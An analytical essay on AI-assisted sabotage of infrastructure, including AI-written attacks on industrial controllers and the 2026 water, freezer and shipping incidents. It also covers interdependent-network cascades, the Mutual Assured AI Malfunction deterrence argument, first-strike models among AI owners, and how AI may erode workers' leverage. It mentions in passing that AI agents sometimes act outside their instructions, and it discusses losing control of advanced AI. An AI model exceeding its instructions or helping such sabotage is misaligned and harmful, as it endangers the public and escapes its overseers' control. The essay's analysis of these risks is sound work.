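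Dragos concludes that the AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours but used only known methods and added no new industrial ones. It also has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. Dragos benefits when utilities worry about such attacks, so this restraint makes its account more believable. For sabotage, the AI's effect on the choice of target may matter more than its speed. In this case, a thief who apparently knew little about waterworks tried to get into one because the AI pointed it out.

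In August 2026, five US agencies warned that unknown attackers were using AI-written scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and start motors. The attackers look for Siemens controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly protected, and disguise their scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory. The sectors most affected include energy, water, chemicals and food.

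NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes this activity as probable reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The agencies list possible consequences, such as damaged equipment and accidents, but report none that happened. They also judge that AI has "dramatically" reduced the skill and time needed to write working attack scripts for industrial systems. This is the strongest official statement that AI helps beyond the office stages, but they give no measurements to support it. Other attackers have gone beyond reconnaissance. In July 2026, an attack hit 30 Minnesota water systems, and TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* tentatively links it to Iran.

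Attacks with physical effects are still rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Another vendor, Orange Cyberdefense, tracked about 7,100 cases of cyber extortion that year and roughly 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul. The two companies count different things, but the gap is so wide that differences in method are unlikely to explain it. Orange Cyberdefense says that none of the incidents its team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Extortion had been rising since 2020, before AI tools were so widespread, and some of the 2026 cases did not involve AI.

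These counts are evidence against AI having already produced a wave of physical sabotage, but weaker evidence about what attackers could do. Harrington points out that criminals mostly want money and governments fear retaliation, so both have reasons other than lack of skill to hold back. According to Adevărul, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop the WannaCry malware in 2017, adds that the major powers build tools for future use, and outsiders see only the tools those powers have already used.

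Dragos sees signs of such preparation. In its 2026 report, quoted by TechTarget, it says several groups aligned with different countries have gone beyond exploring industrial networks and are studying how to disrupt the physical processes. Saboteurs can also attack smaller targets than power stations. In a recent French case that Yeni Şafak mentions, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigerators to spoil food and start fires.

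### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that cyberattacks often achieve less than people fear because attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly they can prepare an attack and produce an effect, intensity is how much damage they do, and control is whether the effects are the ones they wanted. The trade-off arises because attackers turn the victim's own systems against it, so they have to work with machines they did not design, and they usually have to stay hidden until they are ready. Other things being equal, improving one of the three tends to worsen the others. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they do little damage or the wrong damage. Those who want to do serious damage have to reach better-protected systems, which takes longer and gives the victim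 more chances to find them.

His evidence came from Russian operations against Ukraine. The attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 took long preparation and cut the power for a few hours at most. NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017, did far more damage but also spread to other countries, and it cost around $10 billion in total.

AI has most clearly relaxed the limit on speed. GTG-1002 and the Monterrey intruder both did in hours what used to take much longer, and the US agencies say the same about attacks on controllers. Attackers may also gain some intensity or control from the time they save, since a group that gets through the office network in two days instead of a month has four more weeks to study the plant. Some delays remain, because attackers who want to know how a heating plant behaves in a cold spell still have to wait for one.

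AI lets a small group attack many targets at once, as GTG-1002 did, but no case so far shows it making an attack on a single plant more destructive. Robert Lee, chief executive of the security company Dragos, expects that to change. He told the *Financial Times* that Russian groups could feed a model what they have learned from years of operations and then attack on a larger scale. If harm builds up through many moderate injuries, reaching more targets matters even if no single attack gets worse.

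Control has improved least and may have got worse. A model that invents passwords may also misjudge what a valve does, and AI agents sometimes act outside their instructions. AI can read equipment manuals quickly, which should help an attacker predict the effects of a change, but manuals do not cover modifications made by a plant's own engineers. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that his reasonable worst case was an accidental, runaway attack involving some AI, like a faster NotPetya, that forces ambulances to turn back and stops shops from taking payments.

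Poor control raises the extra loss d in the contest model, which should deter some saboteurs. But AI also brings in people who have less to lose. According to CyberScoop's account of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), state-sponsored hackers no longer have a skill advantage over lone criminals. That claim seems too strong for attacks on physical equipment, where the Monterrey intruder failed, but it may be nearly true for the stages that target office systems.

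### How one failure causes others

A poorly controlled attack can do more harm where networks depend on each other. Operators need communications to control power stations, and communications equipment needs power. In a made-up example, six towns, A to F, each have an electrical substation and a telephone exchange. Power lines join the substations in a ring, in the order A, B, C, D, E, F and back to A. Data cables join the exchanges in a line, in the order D, B, A, C, E, F. An exchange fails if its town loses power, and a substation shuts down if its town's exchange fails. Anything cut off from the largest connected group in its own network fails too.

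A saboteur disables substation B. The ring still connects the other five substations, so if the power network did not depend on the exchanges, only B would lose power. But B's exchange now has no electricity, and D's exchange, which was connected only through B, is cut off. Substation D therefore shuts down. This isolates substation C, which lay between B and D on the ring. C's exchange loses power, which cuts off A's exchange, and substation A shuts down as well. Disabling one substation has left four of the six towns without power or communications, and only E and F still have both.

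In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Buldyrev and colleagues calculated whether two large networks with these rules would keep a large connected part after a random share of one was destroyed. If links are random and each point has k of them on average, a single network keeps a large connected part as long as more than 1/k of its points survive the initial damage. For two networks that depend on each other, the threshold is about 2.46/k of the points in the damaged network. With an average of four links per point, a single network can lose up to 75% of its points before it falls apart, while the pair collapses once the initial damage destroys about 39% of one network. The pair collapses suddenly, whereas the connected part of a single network shrinks gradually towards nothing.

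This gives some support to the idea that damage can accumulate unnoticed. Two interdependent networks could absorb repeated losses and look fairly healthy until a small further loss brought both down. But real networks are not random, and few parts of them depend completely on one partner. In the example, only one town would lose power if B's exchange had a backup generator, and the failure would not reach C or A if engineers could run substation D by hand. In follow-up work the same year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual again when fewer points depend on the other network.

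People can also repair what has failed. In the Italian blackout of September 2003, which motivated the work of Buldyrev and colleagues, power and communications failures made each other worse, but most of Italy had electricity again within a day. A cascade can therefore turn a small act of sabotage into a national emergency without anyone losing the ability to run the country.

### Defence and hurried repairs

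Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. AISI staff spent two weeks using several of these models to search a test copy of its research platform, and AISI says they found and fixed several real problems. In August 2026, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Adevărul reports that some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

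For a while, defenders may also have better tools. When Anthropic found how well Mythos could discover weaknesses, it restricted access to the model. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By a cruder measure, the lead was even shorter. Kimi K3 appeared just over three months after Mythos Preview and also completed The Last Ones, though less often. Organisations with early access can use this time to find their weaknesses, but they may not have time to fix them all.

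Many of the useful defences are old. The US agencies tell operators to take their controllers off the internet, replace default passwords and install security updates. These steps work whether or not an attacker uses AI, and in Monterrey a password was apparently enough to stop the attempt on the control systems.

Updates are the hardest of these steps to speed up. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI cuts the time this takes from 30 days to two. An office that installs updates within a week used to be safe but is now exposed for up to five days. A factory that waits for its quarterly shutdown is exposed for about 88 days instead of about 60. The office can close the gap by installing updates within two days, which leaves less time for testing, but the factory would have to stop production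 more often.

US officials have linked rushed software updates to several recent outages, which affected Microsoft services, American air traffic and an internal network of the National Security Agency, according to Adevărul's summary. This second-hand account doesn't explain how the officials reached their conclusion. If they are right, AI has already contributed to disruption on a scale that a saboteur might have hoped for, but through the defenders' haste. Operators who have been through such an outage may wait longer before installing the next update, which would give attackers more time.

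## Sabotage between states

Sabotage lets a state hurt a rival without provoking a war, because the damage is too limited or too hard to trace for the victim to answer with armed force. In a series of attacks in 2026, for example, officials have blamed Iran for some and suspect it of others. The US and Israel have been at war with Iran since February, so attacks on American targets are partly ordinary wartime operations. But hackers also attacked France, which has largely stayed out of the fighting.

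### Water, freezers and ships

On 26 and 27 July, attackers accessed the controllers of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. They changed settings and passwords, which locked operators out of the automatic controls. Weiss (2026), in *FBI probes suspected Iranian cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, reports that operators switched to manual control and that water kept flowing. Some towns asked residents to use less water because little was in storage, according to The National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026). Normal communication with the systems returned by midweek.

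At that point, officials suspected Iranian-backed hackers but called their assessment preliminary, and a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). The attackers need not have used AI, since people have changed passwords on poorly protected controllers without it for years.

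The French attack did more damage. On the night of 11 October, hackers altered the defrosting settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites, most of them supermarkets. The heat ruined food worth tens of millions of euros and started at least 15 fires. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) adds that the hackers targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. In November, a second wave hit more than 100 sites across Europe and reached cold storage used by the French blood service, where staff noticed the rising temperatures in time.

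Four weeks after the October attack, France formally accused Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that also uses the name CyberAv3ngers. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* lists the main evidence: links to the digital infrastructure behind the sabotage, methods that matched the unit's earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi. The infrastructure and methods are stronger evidence than the Farsi, which anybody could plant. Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the attack before France's accusation, but Reuters could not establish exactly how the French had reached their conclusion, and Iran denies involvement. The attribution of the October attack is fairly strong. According to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), nobody had formally blamed any group for the November wave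 by late that month.

AI use in the freezer attacks is suspected but not shown. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, reports that Recorded Future, a security company that tracked the group, found signs that the hackers had set up LiteLLM, a tool for using several AI models through one interface. It also found that servers probably associated with the hackers had communicated with servers hosting Claude. But the company has not determined whether AI played any part in the attacks. An Israeli incident responder thought that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers understand such equipment quickly, but this impression is not forensic proof.

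The impression is plausible because attackers often lack knowledge of the machinery. In an earlier attack on an Israeli food producer, the intruder fixed valves open so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out that sending the command was easy, but knowing which valves to open took an understanding of refrigeration. The security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Claroty already knew what the research should find, which may have helped. If attackers can do nearly as well, AI has begun to shorten the study of the target, the stage where it had previously helped least. The French attack may not have needed much study, however. Several of the refrigeration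 units were obsolete or ran outdated software, and security experts thought the attack had been easy.

The attacks on ships are the least certain of the three cases. By late November, US officials were investigating intrusions on as many as 50 commercial vessels, including tankers. The hackers used known flaws in Fortinet network devices to enter the ships' office systems and then moved into the operational technology. A US official told NPR (*The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties*, 2026) that the hackers could have affected propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo systems, but gave no example of them doing so. The FBI and Coast Guard knew of no disrupted operations or danger to crews, though at least one ship had a long communications blackout and some received bomb threats.

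Iran was a primary suspect and Russia a possible one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, *US eyes Iran as possible culprit in dozens of new cyberattacks*. Gulf News' *Cyber threats targeting 50 ships spark fears of escalating US-Iran conflict* quotes a Trump administration official as saying that investigators had found no evidence of Iranian involvement. Leaked Iranian documents from 2020 show Shahid Kaveh studying ways to damage commercial shipping, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026), but they do not establish Iran's responsibility. As in Minnesota, the known methods do not require AI.

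People working by hand limited the damage in several of these attacks. Water operators ran their plants manually, and blood service staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores. Shipping analyst Lars Jensen thinks hackers could not realistically steer a ship into a bridge, because crews can override the computers. Such human backup is evidence against the third link in the chain, in which damaged societies hand more functions to machines. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because a utility that has to run its pumps by hand every month may eventually want an automatic system to defend it.

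The attacks also suggest that motive has mattered more than AI. In the contest model, penalties and shared dependence restrain a saboteur. But a state already under bombardment and sanctions has less to fear from another penalty, and a state cut off from world trade loses less when trade suffers. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The Irish Times that Iran had clearly signalled it would disrupt the global economy in return for being shut out of it. Claroty's Sean Tufts thinks geopolitics has done more than AI to increase industrial hacking.

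Iran has also been a target. In March 2025, the hacking group Lab Dookhtegan claimed to have cut communications on 116 Iranian merchant ships in an attack timed to coincide with an American offensive against Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen. *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the claim was unverified but that analysts considered the group credible. Neither side has an obvious point at which to stop if each sees its own attacks as retaliation.

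### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give a rival lasting dominance. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

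The trigger for sabotage is a state's bid for a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to dominate every rival. One route to it is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. A rival has reason to fear that the state running such a project could dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and that everyone will be in danger if the state loses control of the AI. The rival therefore tries to disable the project before it is finished.

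It can do so with increasing force:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the trained model, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Striking those data centres or power plants |
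| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect stability because sabotage is much easier than protection. Data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage them. A state that knows this should expect its bid to fail and so should not make one. This requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty. The stalemate would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and would give states time to agree on inspections.

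Some arithmetic shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose a bid costs C and wins a prize V unless rivals disable it, which they do with probability m. A failed bid also brings an extra loss L, for instance through broader hostilities. The expected payoff is

(1 − m)V − C − mL

and the bid is worth making if m is below (V − C)/(V + L). With a prize of 1,000, a cost of 100 and no extra loss, rivals must disable more than 90% of bids to deter them. With a prize of 10,000, they must disable more than 99%. An extra loss of 1,000 cuts the requirement for the smaller prize to 45%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that when the prize is enormous, the threat of wider conflict does much of the deterring. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer to rely on the lower levels, and think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

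### Problems with the threat

A state has to recognise a rival's dangerous project before it can disable it. Nuclear tests can be detected by the tremors they cause, but an intelligence recursion could run in data centres that otherwise serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies with little more than one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program. They also propose having AI systems inspect a site's code and report only whether the site is building a forbidden model, which would protect commercial secrets, though they admit this idea is speculative.

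Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 large AI projects are such bids. Spies who recognise 90% of the bids and mistake 10% of the other projects for bids would flag 45 bids and 95 ordinary projects. If a state attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of its attacks would hit projects that threatened nobody. Inspections would help most with these false alarms, since the owner of a harmless project has a reason to let inspectors in.

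Developers may also spread their work over many sites. Suppose a project uses five data centres, and each attack has an independent 80% chance of disabling its target. If training needs all five centres at once, an attacker who strikes them all has more than a 99.9% chance of stopping it. If any surviving centre can carry on alone, the chance is about 33%. So MAIM depends on AI development continuing to need large sites that work together. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that future development may be less centralised and need less computing. They suggest AI inspections for that case too, though inspectors can examine only the sites they know about.

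The threshold for an attack is also unclear. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a project is at risk of attack if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable danger, and rivals will disagree about this. AI also improves gradually, so a state could approach dominance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on the levels of escalation and on which projects are acceptable. They also describe defining these thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked problems", which have no clear boundaries or final solution. On their account, states would therefore have to keep working to maintain stability.

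Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because a threat deters only people who know about it. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover that limits diplomatic damage. But a government that does not know it was attacked learns nothing about its rivals' resolve. Once it expects secret attacks, it may suspect one whenever a training run fails. US investigators could not determine whether Iran, Russia or somebody else had broken into the ships, and a spoiled training run would probably leave even less evidence.

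A piece of malware called fast16, whose core parts date from 2005, shows that such sabotage is possible. It spread through Windows networks and corrupted the results of engineering simulations. According to Help Net Security, one of its mechanisms activated only when a simulation compressed material to more than 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium or plutonium reaches in a nuclear weapon. Engineers received slightly wrong answers with no sign of a fault. Security researchers identified the malware only about two decades later. The long delay is encouraging for anyone who wants to slow a rival's research in secret, but sabotage can't deter anybody while it stays hidden. The discovery does not show how much work the malware spoiled.

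The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as evidence that a state may consider a preventive attack when a rival is about to become much stronger. But the US did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Leaders who threaten an AI project may also back down, and a state that expects them to may continue its project despite the threat.

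If the threat of sabotage fails to deter states, rivalry could bring people closer to losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Sabotage could increase the danger by damaging a model's safeguards along with its abilities, especially if the developers released it without noticing. MAIM could therefore delay dangerous AI or help produce it, depending on how developers respond to a sabotaged training run.

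### The case for striking first

MAIM assumes that rivals can keep disabling one another's projects. A more pessimistic argument concerns what happens if several projects succeed, and it applies even if the AI systems obey their owners perfectly.

Suppose the first owner of a very capable AI does not stop others from building one, because it lacks the nerve or the means, or fears a nuclear war. More governments, and perhaps companies, then acquire AI systems that can improve themselves. Any owner could order its AI to hide, secretly build factories, design new weapons and attack. On this view, whoever attacks first probably wins, because protecting every city and computer is harder than destroying some of them. The situation resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with a growing number of players.

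The risk of such an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner had an independent 1% chance per year of launching one, five owners would have about a 40% chance of at least one attack within ten years, and fifty owners would have a chance of over 99%. A world with a handful of owners might survive for some time, but a constant annual risk would still accumulate.

The argument may be inconsistent. If a first strike can reliably disable everybody else, the first owner could have used it to prevent rival systems, and there would never be fifty owners. If the first owner could not do that, it is unclear why a later attacker should succeed. One answer is that a cautious leader may put off a feasible attack because it would kill so many people, until a more ruthless leader acquires the same ability. This answer works only if attacks stay decisive as more rivals prepare for them.

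The assumption that attackers have the advantage is also doubtful. It seems most plausible for biological weapons, but in other areas defenders could use their own AI systems to find weaknesses and build protection. Very capable AI advisers might also warn every owner that a fight would be disastrous and propose a bargain instead. But an owner who wants to rule the world could ignore the advice, and rivals might not trust each other to keep the bargain.

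The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to expect restraint, because nine states have them and none has used them in war since 1945. Each additional armed state can also join the others against an aggressor. But an alliance deters an attacker only if enough of it would survive the first strike to respond, and nine states over eight decades are a small sample for predicting how fifty owners of a newer weapon would behave.

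The winner of a first strike would still control its AI, so a few people would rule. But people might give up control before any such war by gradually letting AI systems make each side's important decisions. AI systems, rather than governments, would then in effect decide whether to strike first.

### When a laggard can win

Whether striking first is worthwhile depends partly on timing. In a simple model, two rivals each develop an AI that can plan an attack or a defence. The attack time A is how long the AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, and the defence time D is how long it needs to make its owner safe. The lag L is how far the second rival, the laggard, trails the leader. Both AIs take equally long to develop once work starts, so development time cancels out.

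Count the months from the moment the leader's AI is ready. The leader can attack at A, while the laggard's defence is ready at L + D. The leader's attack therefore succeeds if

A < L + D.

The laggard can attack at L + A, and the leader's defence is ready at D. If the leader chooses to defend, the laggard's attack succeeds if

A + L < D.

If the laggard is 4 months behind the leader and needs 2 months to mount an attack, it can attack in month 6. The attack succeeds if the leader needs 12 months to prepare a defence, but fails if the leader needs only 5. The table also includes a case in which attacks take much longer.

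| Attack time | Lag | Defence time | Leader's attack against laggard's defence | Laggard's attack against leader's defence | Whose attack can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | Month 2 against 16 | Month 6 against 12 | Either |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Month 2 against 9 | Month 6 against 5 | Leader's only |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | Month 10 against 9 | Month 14 against 5 | Neither |

In the first row, the leader can attack in month 2 and the laggard in month 6, but the leader cannot make itself safe by defending. It therefore has a reason to attack first, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. In the second row, the leader can safely defend instead, because its protection is ready a month before the laggard can attack. Faster defence thus helps even the weaker side, because it gives a peaceful leader less reason to attack.

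A longer lag protects a leader that chooses to defend, because the laggard's attack comes later, but it also leaves the laggard exposed for longer if the leader attacks. Uncertainty about the lag may encourage states to defend rather than attack, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead risks being hit while it prepares its own attack. The openness that MAIM requires could remove this uncertainty and show the leader that it can still win.

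The model assumes that a successful attack is final, that a completed defence is perfect, and that attack and defence times are the same for both sides. It also omits retaliation and lost trade, which make attacks less attractive. Suppose victory is worth 100 to a state and peace is worth 60. If a failed attack leaves it with 50, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 20%. That threshold rises to 60% if failure leaves it with nothing.

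The victim's ability to retaliate also separates MAIM from this race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect peace when attack is quick and defence slow, the same conditions that tempt both sides to strike in the timing model. If a state's hackers and missiles work without its data centres, it can still disable the attacker's data centres after losing its own. If it depends on AI to run its cyberattacks or its forces, one successful strike could remove both its AI project and its means of retaliation.

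## Conflict between owners, workers and governments

Governments and employers face the threat of retaliation from their own people as well as from foreign rivals. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and crowds can drive out a government. If AI makes these threats ineffective, ordinary people could lose influence even without sabotage such as attacks on power grids.

### What people can withhold

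According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments also rely on most people to pay taxes and obey the law voluntarily, because they cannot force everyone all the time. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can ignore an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows him. He therefore cannot do too much harm to the part of the population they come from.

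AI could weaken each of these forms of leverage. A strike costs an employer little if AI systems can do the strikers' work. A government loses less by neglecting its schools once most of its tax revenue comes from AI profits. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might have refused an order, and better surveillance could let police stop a protest before it grows. Governments may also prefer AI administrators because, as long as somebody controls them, they take no bribes and build no power base. Citizens might like them too, since crime could fall and public services could improve.

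People would probably lose their leverage in stages. Software could replace tax clerks years before robots could replace riot police, and a government that no longer needs its clerks would still have to keep its police loyal.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with states that depend on oil for income. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil money earns little extra by educating its people. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that depend on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work people do) for income to lose interest in people for the same reason. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, which still needs some workers and eventually runs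 out. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

Oil wealth has not always led rulers to neglect their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, both have had long-serving autocrats, and both later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

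Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would survive advanced AI, because a government could spot nearly every plot and armed drones could defeat an uprising. They also warn that a ruler who buys off the population can always return to repression. They have more hope for countries like Norway, which gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil but was a stable democracy long before it found any. Research they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The comparison with oil states is therefore more a reason to protect existing democracies before AI revenue arrives than a reason to expect them to fail. It may also understate the danger, since even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers.

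### The threat of revolt and the right to vote

Fear of revolt may also explain why many people in the West can vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote mainly to prevent revolution, even though the new voters were likely to tax them.

A much simplified version, which is not their own model, shows what workers could demand under such a threat. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability q, destroys a share m of the country's output and leaves the rest to the workers. If it fails, they get nothing. Workers prefer peace only if owners give them at least

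q(1 − m)

of output. If m is 0.4 and q is 0.5, that share is 30%. If surveillance and armed drones cut q to 0.1, it falls to 6%.

This calculation leaves out several things. Workers can strike as well as revolt, so they would have some leverage even if q were zero. They may also fail to organise, since each would rather let others take the risk, and owners may disagree among themselves or care about workers' welfare. If punishment for a failed revolt costs workers the equivalent of 10% of output, they need only q(1 − m) − 0.1(1 − q), which is 25% when q is 0.5 but negative when q is 0.1. A smaller share also does not necessarily mean poverty. If AI raised output tenfold, 6% of the new output would be twice as much as 30% of the old, though workers would have less power to defend it.

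In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, any revolt the poor attempt succeeds, and q is how often they get the chance to revolt. The rich can respond to the threat of revolt by giving the poor money or the vote. Giving money costs the rich less, but the poor know the payments will stop when the threat passes.

Suppose the poor earn 10 a year, the largest transfer the rich can pay adds another 10, and a revolt would be worth 15 a year to the poor. Democracy is worth 20 a year to them because they can vote themselves the transfer every year. If the rich keep power, they pay the transfer only in years when a revolt is possible. Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any future year. If the poor value next year's income at 90% of this year's, then starting from a year when a revolt is possible, this arrangement is worth 11 + 9q a year to them. At q = 0.5 it is worth 15.5, so transfers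 are enough to prevent a revolt. At q = 0.1 it is worth only 11.9, so the rich have to give the poor the vote to prevent one.

In this model, a rarer threat makes it more likely that the vote is extended. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state without democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

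So the effect of AI depends on how it weakens revolt. If people still had an occasional chance to revolt, elites might have to grant lasting rights when it came. If revolt were never worth more than the 10 a year the poor already earn, elites would have no reason to grant anything. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, because it is hard to exclude people who have already formed parties. A government with automated police might find this much easier, which would make the vote no more reliable than a promise of money.

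The British record fits the argument fairly well. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". After the 1832 reform, 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million still could not. A second reform in 1867 followed an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park. It raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and made workers the majority in every urban constituency.

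Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for the extension of the vote: elites' values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but judge that the threat of revolution mattered more in extending the vote to the poor. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar evidence from other European countries and from Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

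### Breaking machines

People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. In the simplified version, suppose that output is 100 a year and that q is 0.5 this year but will fall to 0.1 next year as employers install AI. A revolt now is worth an average of 30 a year to workers, or 300 over ten years. If they wait, owners need to give them only 6 a year from next year, or 54 over the remaining nine years. Even if owners handed over this year's entire output, workers would receive only 154 over the decade. Owners could promise 30 a year for all ten years, but after the first year they would have no reason to keep the promise.

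Destroying the machines is less drastic than revolt. If it delays the fall in q by a year, workers can demand 30 that year instead of 6, so they gain 24 even if they win nothing else. An individual worker has a weaker incentive, because anyone who takes part risks prison and shares the benefit with those who don't.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Farm labourers had traditionally earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army suppressed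 the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth searched agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to find out where farmers had used the machines, then compared the results with riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of the parishes without a known machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

This comparison alone does not prove that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Soil type had no clear connection with unrest before 1830, but clay parishes had fewer riots once the machines had spread.

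By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, which seems too many when the average parish had 0.31. The newspapers missed most machines (only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers had advertised one), so each recorded machine may represent several others. The evidence that machines caused unrest is good, but the size of the effect is less certain.

Labourers with other options rioted less. In the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as elsewhere. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are only suggestive.

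The riots are weaker evidence that workers attack early. Threshing machines dated from 1786, and farmers had been buying more of them since about 1810. By 1830, many labourers had already lost winter work. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the unrest.

Machine-breaking may nevertheless have gained the rioters some time. The working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas with riots. The published article's conclusions omit this finding, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, sabotage delayed the handover of work to machines, which is the opposite of what the third link in the chain requires.

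The riots may also have helped to widen the vote, although the rioters did not gain it. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and found that voters who had experienced riots nearby became more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examined a parliamentary vote on reform in March 1831 and found that peaceful agitation and mass support also played an important part.

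### Resistance and surveillance in 2025 and 2026

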